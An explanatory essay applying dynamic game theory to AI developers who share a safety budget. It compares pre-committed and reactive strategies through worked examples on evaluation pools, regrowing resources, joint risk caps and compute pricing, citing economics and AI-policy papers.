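# Reactive and Pre-committed Strategies among AI Developers that Share a Safety Budget

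## The question, the players and the kinds of strategy

Companies that build the most capable AI systems compete for customers, researchers and the technical lead. They also depend on things that no single company controls. A catastrophe that starts in one company's data centre would ruin its rivals too, and a better method of testing dangerous models helps everyone who reads about it once it is published. Game theorists treat such situations as dynamic games, in which several players pursue their own goals over time and each player's actions change the conditions that all of them face later.

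Two AI developers share one safety budget. Each can fix its safety effort now and hold to it whatever happens, or watch the other and adjust. Which should it do, and would someone who cares only about safety give the same advice?

The question became practical in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Other heads of AI firms soon backed him. The obvious obstacle, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, is that each firm may think that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. How sound that reasoning is depends on what the rival can see and what it can still change.

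### What developers can share

A shared safety budget is any safety-relevant resource or allowance that several developers share. It can be a pool that they draw down. For example, if a few outside evaluation teams have a fixed number of hours before the end of the year, an hour that one developer books is unavailable to the others. A secret test set also wears out, since every developer that tunes its models against it makes it less informative for all. This pattern is well known in resource economics. *Dynamic Games in the Economics of Natural Resources* (Long, 2010) describes models in which farmers jointly use up the effectiveness of a pesticide because no farmer takes into account the full harm of one more dose.

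The budget can also be a stock that developers build up, such as safety knowledge. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that the leading labs work together on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. The protection from such research may be large. In an illustrative calibration in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 0.36 of what it would have been. Once a lab publishes its safety knowledge, its rivals get the protection without having done the research.

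The budget can also be a cap on a joint total, such as the total risk that developers may create. Risk here usually means a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has yet occurred. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios, to limit each company to something like 1 percent existential risk a month. Under that proposal, the risk one company takes doesn't reduce how much another may take. But the hazards add up, so three companies at 1 percent each create a risk of 3 percent a month, or about 30 percent over a year. A government worried about the total would cap it, and then any risk one developer took would leave less for the others.

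### Plans, rules and threats

The state of a game is the set of quantities that describe the situation at a given time, such as the remaining pool, the safety stock and each developer's capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the state consists of the capabilities of two firms and the current level of safety. Each firm chooses how fast to develop. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means increasing capability only as fast as safety advances.

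A pre-committed plan, or open-loop strategy, is a schedule of actions that a developer fixes at the start and that depends only on the date, such as ten researchers on safety this year and fifteen the next. A reactive rule, also called a Markov or feedback strategy, sets the action from the current state, for example more researchers when the safety stock is low and fewer when it is high. A history-dependent strategy may also depend on past conduct. Two races can be in the same state today even if a developer broke a promise last year in only one of them, and developers can respond differently to the two cases only if they use history-dependent strategies.

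One developer may publish its figures while another hides its own. Janani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games*, work out equilibria for such mixed cases, in which one player observes another but is not observed in return.

Harstad and Liski teach the economics of natural resources through a sequence of simple two-stage games, and a game of that size is enough to tell the strategies apart. Suppose two developers build a common safety stock over two quarters, at the end of which both release new models. The stock starts at zero. At release, a stock of S units is worth 65S − S²/2 to each developer, so one more unit is worth 65 − S: a great deal at first, nothing once the stock reaches 65. Putting in e units in a quarter costs a developer e²/2, so the next unit costs e. (The numbers are invented, so as to come out round.)

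Under pre-committed plans, both developers fix their effort for both quarters at the same time. An open-loop equilibrium is a pair of such plans in which each is the best reply to the other. Each developer adds effort until one more unit would bring no net benefit, which gives e = 65 − S, where e is its effort per quarter and S is the final stock. With two developers each contributing e in two quarters, S = 4e, so e = 13 and S = 52.

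This calculation relies on the strong assumption that once the players have chosen their plans, none of them reconsiders when another deviates from its plan. *Quantitative Comparison of Closed- and Open-Loop Linear-Quadratic N-Player Differential Games* (Cohen and Jian, 2026) states this assumption explicitly. A developer considering cutting its first-quarter effort therefore assumes that the other will keep to its plan.

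Now both developers can see the stock after the first quarter and adjust. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of reactive rules, each the best reply to the others from every possible state. We find it by working backwards.

1. In the second quarter, with X units already in the stock, each developer again adds effort until cost equals benefit. That gives the rule e = (65 − X)/3.
2. So a unit that one developer adds in the first quarter makes its rival do a third of a unit less in the second. (The developer also cuts its own later effort by a third, but at the margin it saves on cost what it loses in safety.)
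3. An early unit is therefore worth only two thirds of what a late unit is worth, and first-quarter effort falls to two thirds of second-quarter effort.

Together, these conditions imply that each developer contributes 10 units in the first quarter and 15 in the second, for a final stock of 50. Both hold back early because each expects the other to do less in response to early effort. Efforts are strategic substitutes when more by one developer leads others to do less, as here, and strategic complements when it leads others to do more. With complements, the incentive to hold back can turn into an incentive to go first.

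The gap between 52 and 50 comes from strategic interaction alone. *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (2024) notes that a single decision-maker in a predictable world follows the same path with a plan as with a rule. With several players, the plan and the rule generally lead to different paths, even when nothing unforeseen happens.

Developer 1 might threaten to do nothing in the second quarter unless developer 2 puts in at least 14 units in the first. If developer 2 puts in only 10, developer 1 would hurt itself by carrying out the threat, because it still wants a safer release. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly history-dependent, that remain best replies after every history, so it excludes such threats. In the two-quarter game, history-dependent strategies therefore lead to the same 10 and 15 as reactive rules. Races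 with no known last date are different, because the prospect of future racing can support pacing in the present.

### Three meanings of "committing"

People who urge developers to commit may mean that all developers should fix their plans at the same time. They may instead mean first-mover commitment, in which one developer publicly makes a binding choice before the others choose. Or they may want a developer to bind itself to a conditional rule, such as "we will match whatever you do". The same two-quarter game gives a different result for each.

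| Arrangement | Developer 1, effort by quarter | Developer 2, effort by quarter | Final safety stock | Payoff to 1 | Payoff to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow reactive rules | 10, 15 | 10, 15 | 50 | 1,838 | 1,838 |
| Both fix plans at once | 13, 13 | 13, 13 | 52 | 1,859 | 1,859 |
| Developer 1 binds itself to a plan first | 5.9, 5.9 | 17.7, 17.7 | 47.3 | 1,920 | 1,641 |
| Developer 1 binds itself to match developer 2 | 14.4, 14.4 | 14.4, 14.4 | 57.8 | 1,878 | 1,878 |

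When both developers fix their plans at the same time, both do a little better than with reactive rules, and the release is a little safer. When developer 1 alone moves first, it commits to contributing very little. Developer 2 makes up two thirds of every unit that developer 1 withholds, so developer 1 saves most of the cost and gives up only part of the safety. This commitment benefits developer 1 but leaves everyone less safe than if neither developer had committed.

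Matching has the opposite effect. Developer 2 knows that developer 1 will match each unit it adds, so it weighs the cost of one unit against the benefit of two. This produces the best joint outcome for the two developers. It assumes that developer 1 can see and match developer 2's effort within the quarter. The commitment to match must also be binding, because at 14.4 units the last unit costs developer 1 twice what developer 1 gains from it. If developer 1 could choose its own form of commitment, it would prefer the stingy fixed plan, which yields it 1,920, compared with 1,878 from matching.

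Models of AI development include cases similar to both one-sided cases. In Gan's model of three racing labs, one lab cuts capability research to the share of compute that the labs would choose jointly. Its rivals then cut theirs from 50 percent of compute to 35, whereas in the two-quarter game more effort by one developer leads others to do less. This still achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that a rule binding every lab would. The nearest case to conditional restraint concerns countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers that pause development, each of which restarts if it detects in time that the other has secretly advanced. Under the paper's assumed payoffs, the benefits of restarting after a breach outweigh the drawbacks and risks, so the threat is credible without an outside enforcer. But mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so the powers may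 not adopt a conditional rule even if it is a good one.

### Time consistency

A plan is time-consistent if a developer that reconsiders it later has no reason to change it, provided everything has gone as expected. The open-loop equilibrium above is time-consistent. After the first quarter the stock is 26, and solving the rest of the game from that point gives 13 units each, as planned.

Now suppose developer 2 moves its safety staff to a product launch and puts in 4 units instead of 13, leaving the stock at 17. Developer 1's plan still has it putting in 13 units in the second quarter. If developer 2 returns to its own 13, one more unit from developer 1 would cost it 13 and bring it 22, so its best reply is 17.5. The plan is no longer optimal once the game has left the path it assumed. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (2023) notes that open-loop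 equilibria lack the *strong* time consistency of feedback equilibria, which stay optimal from any state the game has reached.

First-mover commitment has a worse problem because it can fail even if neither developer has deviated. Long explains that the leader generally has an incentive to abandon its announced path unless something binds it. Developer 1 promised 5.9 units in each quarter to make developer 2 work harder. By the second quarter, developer 2 has done half of that work. If developer 1 expects the other half to follow, it would now rather put in 11.8. That would increase developer 1's safety work in the second quarter, but a developer 2 that expected the change would have done less from the beginning. Developer 1 therefore has to be bound by its plan to get the 1,920.

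### Better for whom?

In the table, moving first raises developer 1's payoff but lowers the safety stock, so whether commitment helps depends on which is measured. Even the developers' joint payoff is a narrow measure. Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as the end of both firms' profits, and Gan leaves out consumers and losses beyond the labs' own stakes.

Strategies should be compared on the probability of disaster as well as on safety effort, because more safety effort may not lower that probability by much. Developers may respond to the extra safety by going faster. In Gan's scenario, every lab's safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent of compute and the labs are left to race. They respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research speed, it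 would be 4.1 percent. These are scenario figures, and Gan takes the initial 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's judgment.

### How the question has been studied

Resource economists have studied this question for half a century. According to Long, they began using dynamic games around 1975 to 1980, at first mostly with open-loop strategies, and have since shifted their emphasis to reactive ones. In *Oligopoly Extraction of a Nonrenewable Common Property Resource*, Reinganum and Stokey (1981) asked which strategies are appropriate for firms that draw on a common deposit, and put "the period of commitment" in their subtitle.

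The useful studies solve the same model twice, once with fixed plans and once with reactive strategies. *Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games* does this for a family of games. When the players in these games deplete a resource, fixed plans conserve more of it than reactive strategies do. *Optimal policies for environmental assets under spatial heterogeneity and global awareness* (2025) derives both equilibria for an environmental game and attributes the difference between them to whether agents react as the state changes.

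Comparisons across models are much less informative. Long reports that in Loury's open-loop model of mining, firms with small deposits run out first, which may leave a monopoly, while in Salo and Tahvonen's feedback model, firms with equal cost parameters end up with equal market shares. The reactive strategies may not be the reason for this difference, because Salo and Tahvonen also assume that extraction costs more as the mine gets deeper.

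Knowing that developers use reactive rules may not be enough to predict what they will do, because there may be too many equilibria. In some of the common-pool games that Long surveys, one equilibrium has rules proportional to the stock, and a continuum of others has more complicated rules.

The choice between reactive and pre-committed strategies sometimes hardly matters. In *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Equilibria in Dynamic Games with Many Players*, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) reason that if each player is small, players react little to one player's deviation, and they investigate when the two equilibria are then nearly the same. Cohen and Jian prove that, in one class of games, the gap between the equilibria vanishes as the number of players grows, provided that each player's costs depend weakly enough on the others. Neither condition seems likely to hold for a handful of frontier developers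 that watch each other closely.

Most models of AI races assume one type of strategy. Fudenberg and Koh classify the models of Armstrong and colleagues (2016) and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) as static games with once-and-for-all decisions. They themselves analyse Markov perfect and subgame perfect equilibria. In Gan's model, labs choose constant research shares, and Gan acknowledges that dynamic strategies could change both equilibrium speed and welfare. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a capability contest between attackers and defenders with constant actions and states that it does not claim a closed-loop equilibrium. Part of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) considers only players who are always safe or always unsafe. Safe and unsafe development are then both equilibria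 when the maximum disaster risk is between roughly 0.52 and 0.92, and below that range only unsafe development is an equilibrium.

Comparing Gan's results with Fudenberg and Koh's would repeat the mining mistake, because the two models also differ in the number of firms, the source of danger and the reward for leading. An AI-safety game solved under both kinds of strategy would settle the matter. Four searches of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 found no such game, though they would have missed work published only elsewhere.

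## Drawing on a shared pool

Suppose a government sets aside a stock of computing time for safety evaluations, lets several developers draw on it as they like, and never replenishes it. Each developer wants to test its current model and will also want to test later ones. This is the simplest shared safety budget, and it can be solved exactly for both fixed plans and reactive rules. The solution and the numbers that follow are original calculations using textbook methods, not published results.

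### A pool that does not refill

N developers share a pool of S units. Developer i draws c_i units a month and receives a payoff of ln c_i, the natural logarithm of its draw. Doubling the draw therefore adds the same payoff whether a developer starts from one unit or ten, and drawing nothing is infinitely bad. Each developer discounts later payoffs at a rate r.

Under a pre-committed plan, a developer takes its rivals' schedules as given, so it knows how much of the pool they will leave. It spreads that amount so that one more unit would be worth the same, after discounting, in every month. With logarithmic payoffs, its draws then shrink at the rate r. If its first draw is c, it uses c/r units in the long run. Together the developers use up the pool, S, so their first draws add up to rS, or rS/N each if they are alike. A single owner would also start by drawing rS. The outcome is efficient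 because no other schedule would make one developer better off without hurting another.

Suppose that under reactive rules every developer draws a fixed fraction of whatever is left. A pool that is 1 percent larger then makes every future draw 1 percent larger, which raises a developer's total payoff by about 0.01/r. One more unit in the pool is therefore worth 1/(rS) to a developer, while one more unit drawn today is worth 1/c. The developer draws until the two are equal, which gives c = rS. A single owner of the whole pool would draw the same amount, so N developers empty it N times as fast.

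Take two developers, a pool of 100 units and a discount rate of 5 percent a month. (That is steep, but test results go stale quickly when new models come out every few months.)

| Month | Pool, fixed plans | Draw per developer, fixed plans | Pool, reactive rules | Draw per developer, reactive rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.5 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 54.9 | 1.37 | 30.1 | 1.51 |
| 24 | 30.1 | 0.75 | 9.1 | 0.45 |
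| 36 | 16.5 | 0.41 | 2.7 | 0.14 |

The reactive developers test more for the first fourteen months than they would under fixed plans, and less after that. Their first draws are N times as large, which gains each of them (ln N)/r, but their draws then shrink at the rate Nr instead of r, which loses each of them (N−1)/r. The net loss is (N − 1 − ln N)/r, or about 6.1 for two developers. To make up for this, each would need 36 percent more evaluation compute every month. With three developers, each would need about two and a half times as much, and with five, about eleven times.

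Why doesn't a developer that can see all this coming leave more in the pool? Because its rival would take part of whatever it left. A unit that developer 1 leaves for later loses value at 5 percent a month, since developer 1 is impatient. Developer 2 also draws 5 percent of it each month. Developer 1 therefore treats the future as though it discounted at 10 percent, or in general at r + (N−1)r. *Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games* proves a general version. In its games, reactive players follow the same path as players with fixed plans who discount more heavily, and the extra discounting equals the combined rate at which a player's rivals respond to the stock. (The proof covers payoffs that are a power of the draw, with an exponent between 0 and 1. The logarithm is the limit as the exponent goes to 0.)

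The more patient developer gets less of the pool. If developer 1 discounts the future at 2 percent a month and developer 2 at 5 percent, they draw 2 and 5 percent of the remaining pool each month. The pool shrinks by 7 percent a month, and developer 1 ends up with two sevenths of the original pool.

The factor of N depends on the payoff being logarithmic. If the payoff is instead c^b/b, where a higher b means that a developer minds an uneven schedule less, reactive rules drain the pool N(1−b)/(1−Nb) times as fast as fixed plans. For two developers, this ratio is 3 at b = 1/4, 2 in the logarithmic case and 1.33 at b = −1. The ratio is smaller when b is low because a developer that badly needs some testing every month leaves more in the pool, even though a rival will take part of it.

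At the other extreme, once Nb reaches 1, no proportional rule is an equilibrium in continuous time, because each developer wants to take its units before the others do. *Non-cooperative resource exploitation by patient players* (Mitra and Sorger, 2014) shows that dividing time into periods restores an equilibrium, since nobody can react within a period. In this model, more players drain the pool faster and more patient players drain it more slowly. But even players who don't discount at all may drain the pool quickly. With two such players and b = 0.75, the paper's equilibrium condition implies that each takes 46 percent of the pool per period, so 91 percent is gone after the first period.

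### A pool that regrows

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) is the classic model of a shared stock. It was motivated by conflicts over international fishing rights, and it gives the countries reactive rules. The fish left after each year's catch replenish the stock by the next year. If x is the stock and c1 and c2 are the catches, next year's stock is (x − c1 − c2)^α, where α lies between 0 and 1 and units are chosen so that a stock without fishing settles at 1. Payoffs are logarithmic, and a payoff next year counts δ times as much as one today. At α = 1 nothing grows back, so the model is the same as the earlier evaluation pool, but in yearly steps.

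Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, solved the same model for fixed plans. As in the evaluation pool, the symmetric equilibrium in fixed plans is efficient, while in the reactive equilibrium countries overfish at every level of the stock. With δ = 0.95 and α = 0.5, each country takes 26 percent of the fish a year under fixed plans, and the stock settles at 0.475. Under reactive rules, each takes 34 percent, and the stock settles at 0.311. Regrowth reduces the loss from reactive rules. In this example, the reactive countries would need 12 percent more fish every year to be as well off as the committed ones, but with the same δ and no regrowth, they would need 33 percent more.

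A growing pool can also survive under plans and disappear under rules. Imagine an evaluation organisation whose staff train newcomers whenever no developer has booked them, so that unused capacity grows by 8 percent a year. With δ = 0.95, two developers with fixed plans leave 95 percent of the capacity unused each year, and it grows by 2.6 percent. Two reactive developers leave 90.5 percent, and it shrinks by 2.3 percent. (Amir and Nannerup make this point too, though their paper attaches each growth formula to the wrong kind of strategy.)

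Reactive rules do badly partly because they don't depend on past behavior. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, let the countries in the fish war remember what each had done, so they can agree on a moderate catch and threaten to return permanently to the reactive rules if anyone exceeds it. The threat is credible because the reactive rules are themselves an equilibrium. Whether it is strong enough depends on δ and α. For two players and a pool that doesn't refill, the threat can support efficient draws whenever a payoff one period ahead is worth at least half as much as the same payoff now. (The condition printed in Amir and Nannerup's paper has a sign error in its last term, where 1 − αδ should be 1 + αδ.) A period is the time it takes to notice an overdraw. Developers that see each other's use of the pool every month can easily meet this condition, but those that find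 out after three years may not.

In this model, more information first hurts and then helps. Players who see nothing reach the efficient outcome, players who see only the stock reach the worst one, and players who also remember past conduct end up between the two, or possibly at the efficient outcome. Amir and Nannerup add that no general result ranks fixed plans above reactive rules, and that there are examples of each doing better.

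Reactive rules have a bad reputation partly because analysts choose proportional ones from among many equilibria. *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* proves that infinitely many equilibria exist if a renewable resource is productive enough. It also proves that, for any length of time, some of them keep the stock very close to its efficient level for at least that long, though players eventually overexploit the resource in all of them.

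Some natural rules are also discontinuous, such as "draw nothing once the pool falls below 20 units." Theorists long lacked a good way to say what the best reply to such a rule is. *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games* (Jaakkola and Wagener, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for best replies that covers such rules in a wide class of games. A regulator that wanted developers to adopt a threshold could use this condition to check whether they would keep to it.

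### Should a regulator ask for plans?

Amir and Nannerup conclude that a regulator could ask all users of a resource to simultaneously submit complete schedules of their draws, and penalise anyone who later departs from theirs. They argue that this would work better than the usual quotas, because a country often gains by exceeding its quota when others keep to theirs, whereas no user gains by departing alone from an equilibrium in fixed plans. The regulator would only need to watch for several users departing together, and would avoid negotiations over quotas.

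The argument depends on the pool being the only link between the users. If developers also compete for customers, a test that lets one of them release sooner takes revenue from the others. Each developer ignores that loss when it makes its plan, so the plans are no longer efficient. The plans are also inefficient if a thinner pool makes each draw more costly, for example because overworked evaluators take longer over every test. However, Long and Wang (2008) find that, under certain assumptions, fixed plans can still be efficient when users envy one another's consumption.

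The symmetric solution makes another difficulty easy to miss. In the evaluation pool, each developer plans to use whatever it expects its rival to leave, so one that expects its rival to use 70 units over time will plan to use 30. Any division of the 100 units is therefore an equilibrium in fixed plans. All of these divisions are efficient, but developers who submit their plans simultaneously can't know which one the other has in mind. If both plan to use 60 units, their combined plans exceed the pool.

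### What the pool could be

How well does this describe anything that AI developers actually share? It depends on what the units are.

Evaluation compute works as a shared pool if it comes as a stock of prepaid credits. Computing time itself can't be stored, so a developer that uses less today leaves no more for anyone tomorrow. Credits granted by a government or a cloud provider can be saved, but developers can still buy more chips, and one with its own data centre may hardly care how fast the grant runs out.

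Outside evaluators' time is also hard to store. It works as a pool when a contract fixes a total number of hours that evaluators can use at any point before some date. Over several years, evaluation organisations hire and train people, so a regrowing pool becomes a better approximation. The logarithm fits poorly here too, because it makes a month without any testing infinitely bad, while a real developer could release a model that no outsider has tested.

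A secret test set fits better than either. It doesn't recover from use, and whatever one developer leaves unexposed today remains available to everyone next month. The units are harder to define, since nobody can say exactly how many more tuning runs it would take to use up a test set.

Suppose instead that the pool is an allowance of cumulative risk. A regulator might let two developers create a total hazard of 0.10 over the whole period, or about a 9.5 percent chance of disaster. Each would use up some of the allowance whenever it trained or released a dangerous model. The calculation above still applies, with each unit standing for 0.001 of hazard. After a year, developers with fixed plans have created a 4.4 percent chance of disaster and reactive developers a 6.8 percent chance. In the long run, the whole allowance is used up under either strategy, so the total chance of disaster is the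 same. Someone who cares only about whether a disaster ever happens would be indifferent between the two strategies, unless something useful could happen before the allowance runs out, such as a safety advance that makes the rest of it unnecessary.

But this reading breaks two of the model's assumptions. Developers can't measure their hazard directly, as they can hours of compute. And when one developer uses some of the allowance, it shrinks the pool and also exposes the other developer to a possible disaster. Neither developer's fixed plan takes account of that direct harm. The result that fixed plans are efficient therefore doesn't carry over to risk.

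### Caps on the joint total

Under a joint cap, the choices open to each player depend on what the others choose, which isn't the case in ordinary game theory. If an evaluation institute has ten test slots a month and developer 2 has booked six, developer 1 can book at most four. A generalised Nash equilibrium is a set of choices that respects the cap and in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice while staying within the cap.

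Such games usually have many equilibria. Suppose two developers share ten slots. Having x1 slots is worth 2 ln x1 to developer 1, which has more models to test, and having x2 slots is worth ln x2 to developer 2. Developer 1 could have nine slots and developer 2 one, they could have five each, or developer 1 could have two and developer 2 eight. All three splits are equilibria, because each developer would like more slots but none are left. The cap therefore doesn't determine how the developers divide the slots, only how many they use in total.

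In 1965 the mathematician J. B. Rosen proposed a way to single out one of these equilibria. A developer's shadow price for the cap is what it would gain from one more slot. When developer 1 has nine slots and developer 2 has one, their shadow prices are 0.22 and 1. Rosen's normalised equilibrium fixes the ratio between the players' shadow prices in advance, and the simplest version sets them all equal. Here that gives 6.7 slots to developer 1 and 3.3 to developer 2, at a common shadow price of 0.3. The institute could reach the same split by charging 0.3 per slot, without knowing anything about equilibria.

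In the evaluation pool, the equal split is the equilibrium with a common shadow price, which is one reason to single it out. However, if developer 1 measured its payoff in different units, its shadow price would change and so would the selected split. A common price is much more meaningful when both payoffs are in money than when one developer counts profits and the other counts lives saved.

The theory for games that unfold over time is recent and still incomplete. In *Generalized open-loop Nash equilibria in linear-quadratic difference games with coupled-affine inequality constraints*, Mohapatra and Reddy (2023) give conditions for an equilibrium in fixed plans over a finite number of periods, when the state changes linearly, costs are quadratic and the joint limits are linear. Each player has its own shadow price for each limit, so the conditions don't by themselves pick Rosen's equilibrium.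 In *Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Difference Games with Coupled Affine Inequality Constraints*, Mohapatra (2026) extends this to games with no final period and notes that they had lacked a general existence theory.

Reactive rules are harder to work with. In *The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria*, Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021) require the players' rules to form a generalised equilibrium at every stage and from every state, and they assign an infinite cost to a player that cannot meet its constraints. Whether a player can meet them depends on what all the others do later, so checking this requires solving the rest of the game first. A stage may also have no equilibrium, or several. If it has several, Laine and colleagues accept any one of them.

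That choice can matter more than whether developers commit or react. For example, two developers might share a pool of 100 units over two quarters, with logarithmic payoffs and no discounting. Under fixed plans with an equal split, each draws 25 units per quarter. If they instead react, and split whatever is left equally in the second quarter, each draws 33.3 units in the first quarter and only 16.7 in the second, because half of anything a developer saved would go to its rival.

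But an equal split is only one possible equilibrium in the second quarter. Suppose instead that each developer has an account of 50 units and gets in the second quarter exactly what remains in it. This is also an equilibrium, and in it one developer's first-quarter draw no longer affects what its rival draws in the second. Each developer again draws 25 units in each quarter, although both can see everything and neither has committed to anything beyond its own balance. If a pool can be metered, dividing it into accounts therefore has the same effect as commitment did in the earlier calculation, though the developers may still disagree about how large the accounts should be.

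### Caps that must hold with a stated probability

A regulator can rarely be certain that a total will stay below a cap, particularly if the total is a risk, so it may ask for 95 percent confidence instead. Suppose the cap is 10 units, and the actual total differs from the planned total by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The developers must then plan for a combined total of no more than 8.4 units. If the standard deviation is 2, the limit falls to 6.7. Poor measurement therefore leaves less of the safety budget for real activity. With the payoffs from the test-slot example, a standard deviation of 1 raises the common shadow price from 0.30 to 0.36.

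Yadollahi, Kebriaei and Soudjani (2025), in *Stochastic Generalized Dynamic Games with Coupled Chance Constraints*, treat this problem for players with fixed plans in general, not specifically for developers. They don't assume that the errors are normally distributed or that the players know the distribution. They replace each probabilistic cap with a stricter cap on an average, which leaves enough margin for a broad family of possible errors. They then look for a variational equilibrium, in which all players have the same shadow price for each cap. Any such solution is an equilibrium of the stricter game, which may also have equilibria where the prices differ between players.

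The solution is only approximately an equilibrium under the original caps. A player might still gain a little by changing its plan, and the possible gain grows with the shadow price and with the gap between the stricter cap and the original one. So the approximation is worst where the cap binds most tightly, which is also where developers have the most reason to seek more than it allows.

### When a rival overdraws

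Fixed plans were efficient in the evaluation pool, assuming that every developer keeps to them. Suppose developer 2 draws twice its planned amount for the first five months, taking 11 extra units, and then returns to its plan. If developer 1 also continues as planned, the pool is empty in month 44, and neither can test anything from then on. In the first section, a deviation meant the plans were no longer optimal, but here it makes them impossible to carry out.

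The definition of an equilibrium in fixed plans doesn't cover what happens next, and this gap isn't limited to the example. Mitra and Sorger define equilibrium only for strategies under which the players together never ask for more than the stock, and remark that no assumption about the model's basic ingredients could guarantee this. They note that an earlier author used an ad hoc rule to divide the stock whenever the players asked for too much.

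In practice, one of the two developers has to give way:

- If developer 1 gives way, it has to cut its draw in month five from 1.9 units to 1.4, and all its later draws by the same 28 percent. Developer 2 keeps its 11 extra units at no cost.
- If developer 1 insists on its planned 50 units, developer 2 has to make the same cut. It has then gained nothing except a worse schedule.

Amir and Nannerup's claim that no single user gains by cheating relies on the second case. The cheater has to believe that the others will keep drawing as planned even while the pool runs out. But once the cheater has taken the extra units, a developer that is free to adjust would rather cut its own draws than be left with nothing later. Amir and Nannerup call their equilibrium in fixed plans subgame perfect, but they show only that it is time-consistent.

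Reactive rules avoid this problem. Suppose developer 2 draws 10 percent of the pool a month instead of 5, again for five months. Developer 1 keeps drawing 5 percent of what remains, so by month five it draws 2.4 units instead of 3.0. After developer 2 returns to its old rule, both draw 22 percent less than they otherwise would have, but the pool never runs out. Reactive developers cope better than pre-committed ones when somebody misbehaves, although they waste more of the pool when all goes well.

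A regulator that prefers fixed plans therefore has to decide in advance who is served first when the pool is short. Developers can rely on their plans if any overdraw comes out of the offender's own later allotment. But if the institute serves whoever books first, a plan gives a developer little protection, and the developer would do better to book early.

### Charging for compute instead of rationing it

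A common shadow price suggests putting a price on the resource, which is a simpler policy than setting a cap and dividing it up. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies this policy for compute. Because developers use compute both to make their systems safer and to make them more capable, the case for pricing it is less obvious than it looks.

In their model, each developer buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. Winning is worth 1 if no disaster occurs, and a disaster costs every developer an amount d. In the main version, each developer can cause a disaster independently, and the odds that it doesn't are

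s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ), with p = B · X_p^β.

X_s and X_p are the compute a developer spends on safety and on performance, and p is its performance. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of spending are, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe.

When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the world safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. A higher price makes developers buy less compute for both safety and performance. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and each developer halves both purchases. If θ is 1.5, the odds that it avoids a disaster rise by 19 percent, because the weaker system is so much easier to control. If θ is 0.5, they fall by 16 percent, because the loss of safety research matters more. Whether a government should tax or subsidise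 compute therefore depends on θ, and nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that safety improves with compute on certain benchmarks, but say there is far less such evidence than for performance.

What if the seller can charge each developer a different price? Here the results go against simple intuitions:

1. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as one wishes. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can afford to spend on safety. A small subsidy can have the opposite effect, because it may only intensify the race. The result also assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. If better performance is valuable in itself, the favoured developer has a reason to keep pushing.
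2. If one developer gets more performance out of its compute, it is usually safer to subsidise that developer than its rival when θ is high, since a bigger lead relieves the pressure on it. When θ is low and every developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the weaker one is safer. In an example where one developer is twice as productive and the subsidy halves its price, no subsidy at all is best when θ is very high.
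3. It isn't always safer to help the more cautious developer. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is far harder to achieve than the other does, then subsidising the worried one is better. If they disagree only somewhat, it may be worse. And when caution means expecting a disaster to be more costly, it is often better to subsidise the less cautious developer. That developer would otherwise cut corners to keep up, while the cautious one gives up less safety when it falls behind.

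Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that these are patterns in computed equilibria, not theorems. They solved the model numerically at a large but finite set of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held at all of them.

Pricing compute also differs from pricing test slots. A slot with an outside evaluator is useful mainly for safety, so a market-clearing price gives the slots to the developers that value them most. Compute is useful for both safety and speed, so a government that can tell the two uses apart would do better to make it cheap for evaluations and expensive for training than to set a single price. Developers would then have a reason to label their training runs as evaluations.

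Each developer in the model chooses only once, so a plan and a rule are the same, and the result doesn't show how developers would respond to one another's purchases over several years. Jensen and colleagues suggest further work on a version with several periods and on a compute discount for developers that commit to a level of safety. The effect of a price is clearer in the evaluation pool, where a reactive developer overdraws because it ignores how a smaller pool harms its rivals. With two developers, a charge on each unit would restore the efficient schedule without requiring either to commit, if it made each draw 2.5 units at the start instead of 5, and 2.5 percent of the pool from then on. The charge would have to rise as the pool ran down, so the government would itself need to commit to a schedule or a rule for setting it.

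## Building a shared stock of safety

A developer that publishes safety knowledge leaves more for the others to use, whereas drawing on an evaluation pool leaves them less. The danger in this case is that developers contribute too little. The calculations in this section are original unless credited to a source, and a published solution of a closely related game confirms the main ones.

### Three steady states

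N developers build a common stock of safety knowledge, S. Developer i adds u_i units a year at a cost of u_i²/2. A share d of the stock goes out of date each year, because methods that work on one generation of models may fail on the next. T is the stock that would make everyone's systems safe enough, and here the developers know its value. While S is below T, each developer loses (q/2)(T − S)² a year. They discount the future at rate r.

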